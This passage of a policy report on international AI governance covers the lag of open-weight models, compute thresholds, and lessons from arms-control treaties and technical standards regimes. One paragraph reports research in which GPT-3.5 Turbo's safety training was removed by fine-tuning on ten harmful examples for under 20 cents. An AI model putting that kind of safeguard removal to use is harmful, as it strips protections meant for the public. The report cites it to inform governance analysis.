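A state that cannot train a frontier model can still get one if a developer publishes the weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. In April, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored about 159. An earlier measurement by Epoch AI had put the lag at three months, so the lag does not seem to be shrinking.

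The evidence on hacking is more worrying. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks, but in the network attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so the results may overstate what these models could do against a well-protected company. The comparison covers closed models only up to February. AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability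 that two closed models made in April.

Other measurements suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests may underestimate the overall gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, adds that standard tests give an incomplete picture because they use simple software instead of the coding tools the models have trained with. But even eight months is much less than the two years it took to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention.

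Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K2.5, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes. Those eight chips would have cost about $250,000 in 2025, and the smallest cluster the MIRI draft would monitor has twice as many. Running hundreds of agents at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face, would take more hardware, so states with large data centres could still do more damage.

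Removing a model's safeguards costs even less. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers overcame the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The model's weights were private, but OpenAI let customers adjust it, so keeping weights private does not by itself prevent tampering. It does let a company stop offering the service, which is no longer enough once the weights have been published, because they can't be recalled.

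Almost every state could host someone who runs a dangerous open-weight model, but very few have a developer able to publish one. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, notes that these models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that rules governing only Western developers don't cover them. An agreement between the United States and China to test models before publishing them would cover most of this risk for future models, but it would not cover models already released.

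Gomes objects that restricting open-weight models would push users towards less visible channels and make poor countries more dependent on foreign clouds. The evidence for the first claim is largely about chip smuggling and employees who use forbidden AI tools, which doesn't directly show what would happen if developers withheld weights. The second claim is harder to answer, since many countries have no GPUs for training and can only adapt models that others publish.

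### How better methods change the count

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, so more people can train a given model. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on the index, while Kimi K2.5 took just over a quarter as many and scored 148.

How fast this happens is disputed. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, the number of years before a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today takes only 10²⁴ is:

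log(100) / log(g)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | If the count starts at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | Early 2031 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | Mid-2029 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | Second half of 2028 |

A developer could then get the result in four months with 100 H100s instead of 10,000, and the chips would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. Universities and medium-sized companies in many countries could afford that. With 758 H100s, the threshold in the new US rule, a run that takes more than four years today would take about 15 days. Any limit on computation, including the MIRI draft's, would have to fall over time.

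The spread could be slower than this for several reasons. Some improvements work best in very large training runs, so a small developer would gain less from them. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and a newcomer still needs good data, skilled staff and computing power for experiments. Part of a modern model's ability also comes from computing for longer when it answers, which requires computing power even after training.

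Other omitted factors could increase the number of states. Chips are getting cheaper for the same performance, and a developer can save much of the work by training its model on a stronger model's answers. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so there will be more chips to rent or smuggle.

The calculation is also for matching an old model, which is much easier than building a leading one. A developer with 10,000 chips can use the same improved methods to train a far more capable model. On the slowest estimate, a newcomer with 100 chips would match a 2026 model in 2031, when the leaders would have had four more years of progress.

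How much protection this gives depends on the danger. Defenders with newer models may already have found the software flaws that an old model can exploit, though that helps only those who install the fixes. A model able to help design a pandemic pathogen would remain dangerous even if far better models existed, unless vaccines and other defences had improved. To guard against that danger, the few states that can train such a model today would have between 1.7 and 4.2 years to bring many more into an agreement, but less than a year if a developer published an equivalent model at the current lag.

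## How past treaties won members, and why some did not

Negotiators who wanted to bring most states into an AI agreement within a few years would have to work much faster than their predecessors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took about 14 years from its opening for signature to reach nine in ten of the world's states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) took nearly twice as long. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took 22 years to reach every state. The UN's norms for how states should behave in cyberspace won universal endorsement within months, but they are not binding.

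| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | NPT (1968) | CWC (1993) | CTBT (1996) | UN cyber norms (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss of the ozone layer | More states with nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear test explosions | Cyberattacks by states |
| Who had to join first | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | US, Britain, Soviet Union and 40 others | Any 65 states | 44 named states | Nobody; experts from 20 states wrote them |
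| Inducement | Money, and a ten-year delay for developing countries | Civil nuclear technology | Trade in chemicals and help with their peaceful use | Monitoring data and training | Promises of cooperation |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in the controlled substances | Loss of most nuclear imports, added later by suppliers | Loss of trade in some listed chemicals | None | None |
| Checks | National reports, compared with measurements of the air | Inspections of nuclear material | Inspections, including of private factories | Sensors worldwide; inspections only once in force | None |
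| Growth | All states by 2009 | 178 parties by 1995 | 182 parties by 2007 | 178 ratifications by 2024 | General Assembly endorsement in 2015 |
| Holdouts in 2026 | None | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan; North Korea left | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | 18, including the US, China, Russia and India | None |

### Why every state joined the Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s, refrigerators and many spray cans contained CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments first agreed to the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which parties share research and data but do not have to cut anything, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two and a half years later.

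Article 4 of the Protocol required parties to stop importing the controlled substances from non-parties, and later to stop exporting to them. Parties also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods that non-parties had made with CFCs, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator but not on a clean circuit board. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods made with AI would have the same problem.

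Developing countries that used little of the substances could delay their cuts by ten years. The delay was not enough for China and India, which stayed out and asked for money. In 1990 richer countries agreed to pay, and the Multilateral Fund began work in 1991. China joined the treaty that year and India the next. The Fund has since given $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

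The rival explanation is that joining was easy because substitutes were cheap. Manufacturers could fill spray cans with ordinary hydrocarbons, and electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The United States also had a strong reason to act even if other countries did not. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited American government estimates that making the cuts alone would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits.

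This is a better explanation of why states could afford the cuts than of why they joined, since a state can switch to a substitute without ratifying a treaty. The rules also helped to create the substitutes. DuPont stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected regulation, and resumed in 1986.

Two later amendments offer a rough test of the trade penalty. One of them, the Beijing Amendment of 1999, extended the trade limits to HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs. In 2013 the limits began to apply to developing countries that had not accepted the amendment, and by December 2014 all 197 parties had ratified it, according to a ratification table on a Taiwanese government website. The deadline probably led some of the last parties to ratify, though the dates alone don't establish that.

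The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The penalty for staying out, a set of trade limits, does not start until 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had already ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. That most states joined so long before the penalty suggests that substitutes and money persuaded them. But the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, had hoped every party would ratify by November 2026. The 22 that had not include Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Kazakhstan, and some may wait until the penalty is closer.

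Donors also have to keep contributing. The Fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reported that the treaty's expert panel put the need for the next three years at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. Governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new. At 2025 prices, $360 million would buy fewer than 12,000 H100 chips. An AI fund of this size could train incident-response teams in many countries, but it could not give each of them a large data centre.

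The Protocol did change what states do. It has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have also met their first HFC targets, and world HFC consumption peaked in 2023.

Scientists can check such reports by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one CFC were rising although countries had reported almost no production, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. KT Press describes a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23. Scientists have no similar way to detect an AI incident that a company leaves out of its report.

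Inspectors could in principle count training computation, much as customs officers weigh CFCs. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But the thresholds in the proposals they reviewed run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, because nobody knows where the danger starts. A training limit also lacks the Protocol's other advantages. No cheap substitute does everything a frontier model does without the danger, and the United States, which led the push for ozone cuts, rejects global regulation of AI. Testing before release fits the Protocol's model better, because a tested model can replace an untested one at modest extra cost, unless the tests reveal a problem that the developer cannot fix.

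### Civil nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

States that forgo nuclear weapons under the NPT also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, other parties promise to share civil nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty could not take effect without the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, but all three wanted it, and it entered into force in less than two years.

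States outside the treaty could also get civil nuclear technology, which weakened it as an inducement to join. India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. The main suppliers then formed a group to control exports. In 1992 they agreed to sell only to buyers that allowed inspection of all their nuclear facilities, but they exempted India from this rule in 2008.

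An ally's protection probably did more to keep rich countries from building their own nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* counts 33 states that rely on another country's nuclear arsenal. They include Germany, Japan and South Korea, where talk of acquiring nuclear weapons grew in 2025 and early 2026. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* links the wider revival of interest in nuclear weapons to American attacks on states without them and to doubts about American protection. The most recent NPT review conference, in spring 2026, failed.

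The equivalent for AI would be secure access to another country's models. A state with that access has less reason to train its own, but only while it trusts the supplier not to cut it off.

North Korea shows how a state can join a treaty, benefit and leave. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union promised it power reactors. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match the evidence. It gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal in March 1993, but suspended it a day before the period ended. The next year it agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. After that deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving immediately, on the grounds that it had only one day of notice left to serve. It tested a bomb in 2006.

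The parties have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. In an AI agreement, a state could likewise accept chips and training, then withdraw and keep both. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters, but someone would have to enforce that rule, and nobody forced North Korea to give up its plutonium.

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. They can also count AI chips, but they can't keep track of model weights this way, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. The leading nuclear states wanted the NPT partly because it restricted others and let them keep their own arsenals. Washington and Beijing might accept an AI rule that favored them in the same way, though India's objection to the NPT would apply to that rule too.

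### Inspections and trade limits for chemicals

The CWC bans chemical weapons for every member, so it avoids the NPT's division into two classes of member. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, and the wider treaty opened for signature less than three years later.

The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their risk and their civilian uses. Parties may not trade chemicals on the first list with non-parties. Since 2000 the ban has also covered the second list, except in low concentrations. To sell non-parties chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in bulk, parties need a certificate from the buyer's government that the purpose is peaceful.

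These limits seem to have helped bring in the United States. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the country stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so in April 1997, five days before the treaty entered into force. A similar penalty for AI might work best if it gave companies such as Google a reason to press their government to join.

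The treaty also offers the closest precedent for inspecting an AI developer. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private factories as well as military sites, and a factory may cover equipment that would reveal trade secrets. Any party can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and MIRI modelled the procedure in its draft on this one. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared a counter-accusation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A right to inspect data centres could go unused for the same reasons.

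Norwegian People's Aid lists only four states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt says it will not join while Israel stays out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the threat of losing some chemical imports has little effect on Egypt.

By the 1990s most armies had little use for chemical weapons, because conventional ones did the job more reliably. Few generals would say they have little use for AI. Chemical weapons are also easier to identify than unsafe AI models, since laboratory tests can show whether a sample contains sarin, while no test can yet certify that a model is safe.

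### Forty-four required names

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 partial ban allowed. Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, according to *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). An AI treaty would need a similar duty because companies, not governments, train most frontier models.

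Seventy-one states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 180 days after 44 states named in an annex, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations, have ratified it. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) calls this requirement probably the treaty's most important article after the ban itself.

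Britain, China and Russia insisted that India, Pakistan and Israel be among the states that had to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it could take effect, because they did not want to give up testing while those three could continue. India refused to accept this requirement, which was set without its agreement, and blocked consensus at the talks in Geneva. Supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

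In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*. The treaty is still not in force, because nine of the 44 are missing:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

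Russia justified this by pointing out that the United States had never ratified the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate had rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. In a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supporters of the treaty regretted that the missing states had made no progress for many years.

The clause was demanding even if each state was likely to ratify. If each of the 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. If any 40 were enough, the chance would be about 93%. In reality the decisions are linked, since Pakistan's decision depends partly on India's, and China's on that of the United States. Only 35 of the 44 have ratified, which is too few even for a requirement of 40.

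Without the clause, the treaty could have entered into force for the states that had ratified it, and on-site inspections could have begun, but the nine would still not have been bound. The NPT also required ratification by certain named states, but those states had sponsored it. An AI treaty could safely require ratification by the chip suppliers' home states only if their governments wanted the treaty.

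Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. There have been more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The rate fell from about 40 a year to less than one every two years. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three states on the list that never signed, carried out all the recent tests.

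The treaty only partly explains the restraint on nuclear testing. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing between 1990 and 1992, before negotiators agreed on the text. They could also check their weapons with computer simulations, using data from hundreds of earlier explosions. Norwegian People's Aid sees a continued risk of new tests in China, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

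Supporters built the treaty's monitoring system without waiting for it to enter into force. By mid-2026 they had certified 307 of the 337 stations and laboratories planned across 89 countries. Signatories get the data, which can also help warn of tsunamis, and training in how to use it. States could build an AI incident-reporting network in the same way while they negotiated a treaty. A limit on AI training is harder to monitor than a ban on nuclear tests, because training runs don't produce seismic signals like those from nuclear explosions.

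### Norms that everyone endorsed

The cyber norms were the least demanding of these agreements. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure or emergency response teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should also help when asked and report software vulnerabilities responsibly, according to The Indian Express.

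Russia's expert helped to write the norms, which the General Assembly endorsed on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers with this attack and with NotPetya.

The next group of experts ended in 2017 without agreeing on self-defence and the laws of war. The General Assembly then set up two groups, one that Russia had proposed and one that the United States supported. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. A permanent UN forum has since taken over, but it also has no binding powers. The Indian Express argues that the norms built habits of consultation and a common language, but that with AI there may not be time for another decade of talks.

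The norms may have made it easier to criticise an attack, but they did not stop states that wanted to attack. Hacking tools are code that anyone can copy, so they cannot be counted, and states have no other way to get the same intelligence as cheaply. The leading states wanted the text but also wanted to keep their own cyber forces. The Bletchley Declaration and other AI declarations are in a similar position. The norm on vulnerabilities comes closest to AI incident reporting, but it sets no deadline.

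### What happened when members broke the rules

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements for lessons about AI: the CWC; the IAEA, which verifies compliance with the NPT; the START nuclear treaties; the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC); and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls. They described the purpose, powers and governance of each, and looked for a case in which a member failed to comply.

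| Arrangement | What a member did | How others found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and NPT | Iran worked on nuclear weapons in secret | An exile group revealed it in 2002 | Inspections, UN sanctions and a 2015 deal that the US left in 2018 |
| New START | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended the treaty in 2023 | Openly | The US revoked Russian inspectors' visas |
| CWC | Syria used chemical weapons after joining | OPCW investigations | Syria lost rights in the OPCW; Russia protected it in the Security Council |
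| Wassenaar Arrangement | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Openly, in meetings | Other members set their own controls |
| BWC | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with over 50,000 staff | Defectors revealed it in 1989 and 1992 | No penalty under the treaty |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and they blame the failure of the Biological Weapons Convention on its reliance on members' own reports. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add checks because it worried that inspectors could expose commercial secrets and that a member that cheated could still hide work at undeclared sites. AI developers and governments could raise both objections to inspections of data centres.

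Wasil and colleagues looked for a violation in every arrangement, so their qualitative study cannot be used to estimate how common violations are. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of how badly a state wanted the weapon.

The way violations were discovered also complicates their conclusion. Insiders or exiles exposed both large secret programmes in the sample. Iran was already subject to IAEA inspections when exiles exposed its programme, and inspectors then confirmed much of what the exiles had said. For AI, this suggests that protecting whistleblowers may matter as much as a right to inspect.

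Treaty violations have been harder to punish than to detect. The IAEA and the OPCW can report serious cases to the UN Security Council, but any of its five permanent members can veto a response. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, are both permanent members, so if an AI agency relied on the Council for enforcement, either country could veto a response to its own violations.

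An agreement between two powers avoids this kind of deadlock among many members, but it can fail when relations between them worsen. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

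### Membership and effect

The number of parties is a poor measure of what a treaty achieves. The BWC has 189 parties, and one of its founding members ran the largest secret programme in the sample above. Nuclear testing nearly stopped under a treaty that never entered into force. Researchers also face a selection problem, because states tend to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. A government that has never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining the NPT, so its later compliance is little evidence that the treaty works.

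Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study of the NPT and still found that states that had ratified it were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This supports the view that the treaty had an effect of its own, although no statistical method can fully capture what governments privately intended when they joined.

In 2013 Thomas Bernauer and colleagues compared more than 200 global environmental treaties to see which features went with wider membership. Fewer states joined treaties with very specific obligations, while more joined those that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes. Monitoring and enforcement did not seem to discourage states from joining.

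In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies and concluded that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects. Of the design features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to improve the results.

These two studies suggest that negotiators who drop enforcement to attract more members may lose much of the treaty's effect and gain few members. How specific to make the obligations is a harder choice, because a vague duty to test models would probably attract more states than a precise one but would be easier to evade. However, Bernauer and colleagues studied environmental treaties, whose inspectors rarely ask to see anything of military value. Governments may be less willing to accept inspectors in a data centre that their armed forces also use.

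## How technical standards spread across borders

A technical standard can change what companies do in countries that had no vote on it. Most of the treaties in the previous section took decades to gain nearly all their members, but a government must meet international safety standards before its airlines can open routes to New York. Standards for aircraft, ships, banks and consumer goods have spread because somebody abroad can refuse a flight, a ship, a payment or a sale when the standard isn't met.

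| Standard | Who enforces it | What a holdout loses | What states without a vote do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | Governments of the countries airlines fly to | New routes and ticket-sharing deals | Comply in part, more in law than in practice |
| Ship safety | Inspectors in foreign ports | Time in port, then access to it | Their ships must comply or stay away |
| Rules against money laundering | Banks and investors | Foreign capital | Usually change their laws |
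| EU product rules | EU authorities | Sales in the EU | Nothing, but their companies often comply |

### Air routes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for everything from pilots' licences to accident investigations. Its 36-member Council adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all member states disapprove, according to teaching material from McGill University. ICAO now has over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and says a new one typically takes about two years.

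Since 1999 ICAO has audited governments to see whether they can supervise their own airlines and airports. An audit has up to 790 questions, and a state's score is the share of the applicable ones that it answers satisfactorily. By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 states but not six others, including Somalia and Yemen, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. ICAO cannot ground operators, but if a state creates an immediate risk by letting one fly below the minimum standards, ICAO informs all its members, and each decides what to do.

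The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricts airlines from countries that fail to meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It rates the governments of countries whose airlines serve the US market or want to. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country that fails goes into Category 2. Its airlines may continue their existing flights under closer supervision, but can add new ones only by hiring aircraft and crew from an approved carrier. Because the FAA tests countries against ICAO's standards instead of its own, a bad rating is harder to dismiss as American protectionism.

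A bad safety rating can last for years. The FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, partly because its regulator had too few technical officers. Thailand resolved a serious ICAO concern in 2017 but did not recover its US rating until April 2025 (Reuters, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, 2025). The final reassessment alone produced 36 findings to correct (CAAT, *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*, 2025). Mexico took more than two years to recover its rating after its downgrade in May 2021, although the FAA repeatedly sent experts to help. The downgrade also hurt American airlines, which could not sell seats under their own names on Mexican flights (AviTrader, *FAA reinstates Mexico's category 1 aviation safety rating*).

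Audits have improved laws more than supervision. Across 159 states, the average ICAO score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Scores for legislation, staffing and guidance rose by 9.6 percentage points on average, but scores for licensing, surveillance and fixing known problems rose by about 3.7. When auditors returned to a state, they found improvement in 50 cases and decline in 39. In western and central Africa, the average score for fixing known problems was 36%, about half of Europe's. But a country need not be rich to score well. South Africa reached a preliminary 95% in April 2026, according to Deneys (2026).

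An AI agency could audit governments in the same way, as Trager and colleagues propose. But the FAA's rating matters to Thailand because Thai airlines want to land in the United States. Most countries have no frontier AI developer whose products other countries could refuse, so failing an AI audit would do them little harm. If the United States failed, few governments could refuse American models without harming themselves. ICAO has audited the FAA too, but it found no significant safety concern, as The Air Current reported, so that audit did not test how other states would respond if the United States failed.

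### Ports and flags of convenience

Amendments to shipping treaties once typically needed explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, which led to long delays. The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, now uses "tacit acceptance" for several of its conventions, which means that silence counts as agreement and an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, an amendment is blocked if more than a third of the parties object, or if parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. An AI treaty could use this procedure to lower a training threshold every year as methods improve, though only for states that had already joined.

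Port inspectors can board a foreign ship, check its equipment and papers, and detain it until the owner fixes any serious faults. Parties to the safety treaty have agreed not to treat ships from non-parties more favourably than their own, so a shipowner gains little in those ports by registering the ship in a country that hasn't joined. Inspectors in Asia and the Pacific made 35,546 inspections in 2025 on ships from 111 flags and found faults in about 65% of them, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*.

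These inspections are necessary because owners can choose their regulator. A ship is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, and a Greek owner can register in Liberia or the Marshall Islands for lower taxes and fewer restrictions on hiring. States that offer these "flags of convenience" earn fees from the owners they are supposed to supervise. Many flag states also leave technical inspections to private classification societies, which the owners pay.

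Ports limit the damage by sharing their inspection results. The Paris MoU (2026), an inspection agreement among European countries and Canada, puts each flag state with at least 30 inspections in three years on a white, grey or black list. The group also rates classification societies, and both ratings feed into each ship's risk profile, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. Ships with riskier profiles are likely to be inspected more often. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for years, which suggests a registry can compete for shipowners and still protect its reputation.

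Some owners evade the system anyway. Detentions in the Paris MoU region rose from 4.03% of inspections in 2024 to 4.18% in 2025, and 19 ships lost access to its ports. Since 2022 a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers, some under false flags, has carried Russian oil, and port inspectors cannot board tankers that never call at their ports.

Argentina's offer of limited liability to AI companies resembles a flag of convenience. A developer could incorporate in Buenos Aires while its engineers and customers stayed elsewhere. Other governments could respond as ports do with foreign ships, by inspecting any product sold in their markets, wherever the company is registered.

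### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, writes the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its rules through the FATF itself or its regional partner bodies. Assessors from other countries review each jurisdiction. The FATF can put a jurisdiction with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until it completes an agreed plan.

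The FATF does not fine countries on its grey list, but banks abroad ask more questions about payments from them and sometimes close accounts because the extra checks cost more than the business is worth. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The estimate is uncertain because the weaknesses that put a country on the list may also drive investors away, and statistical controls can only partly separate the two effects.

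Even countries outside the FATF respond to being listed. Pakistan, which belongs only to a regional body, was on the list from 2018 to 2022, and its parliament passed more than a dozen laws in 2020 to get off it. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely than others to make terrorist financing a crime.

Critics object that most of the burden falls on poor countries. They have fewer officials to carry out an action plan, their banks depend more on foreign ones, and ordinary people lose money when remittances become more expensive. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list, although assessors in 2016 found the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Firms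 in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than those in rich countries. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time.

An AI grey list would have to start from an assessment that governments accepted. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined how prepared 24 countries were to manage frontier AI, but warned against treating its results as a ranking. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If a grey list included most of the world, countries would not be embarrassed to be on it. Investors would also need a reason to care about the list, and banks don't risk a fine for lending to a country that has no AI incident office.

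### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies apply EU rules outside the EU. She expects this when the EU has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, strict standards, and customers who cannot easily move away. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make separate products for different markets.

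Apple has applied one EU rule worldwide and another mainly in Europe. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple put USB-C on the iPhone 15 in every country, because making a second design would have cost more than it was worth. When the EU made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple allowed them on European iPhones and kept its old rules in most other countries, because software can check where a user is.

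Suppose an AI developer would earn 100 from selling in the EU, and complying with the EU rule there costs 20. Building a separate EU version would cost another 30, while applying the rule everywhere would cost another 10 in slower releases. The developer would keep 70 by applying the rule everywhere and 50 by building a separate version, so it applies the rule everywhere. If a location filter cuts the cost of a separate version to 2, the developer keeps 78 by building one, and the rest of the world gets no protection from the rule. If compliance costs 110, the developer leaves the EU market.

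The three measures in this report would therefore spread differently. If a developer tests for the EU whether a model can design a pathogen, the results are also useful in Brazil, where it sells the same weights. Incident reporting is easy to confine to one region, because a company can report to the EU only the incidents that harmed Europeans. A European limit on training would probably lead developers to sell a smaller model in the EU and a larger one elsewhere.

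### What the EU can demand

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

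Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. A signatory should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

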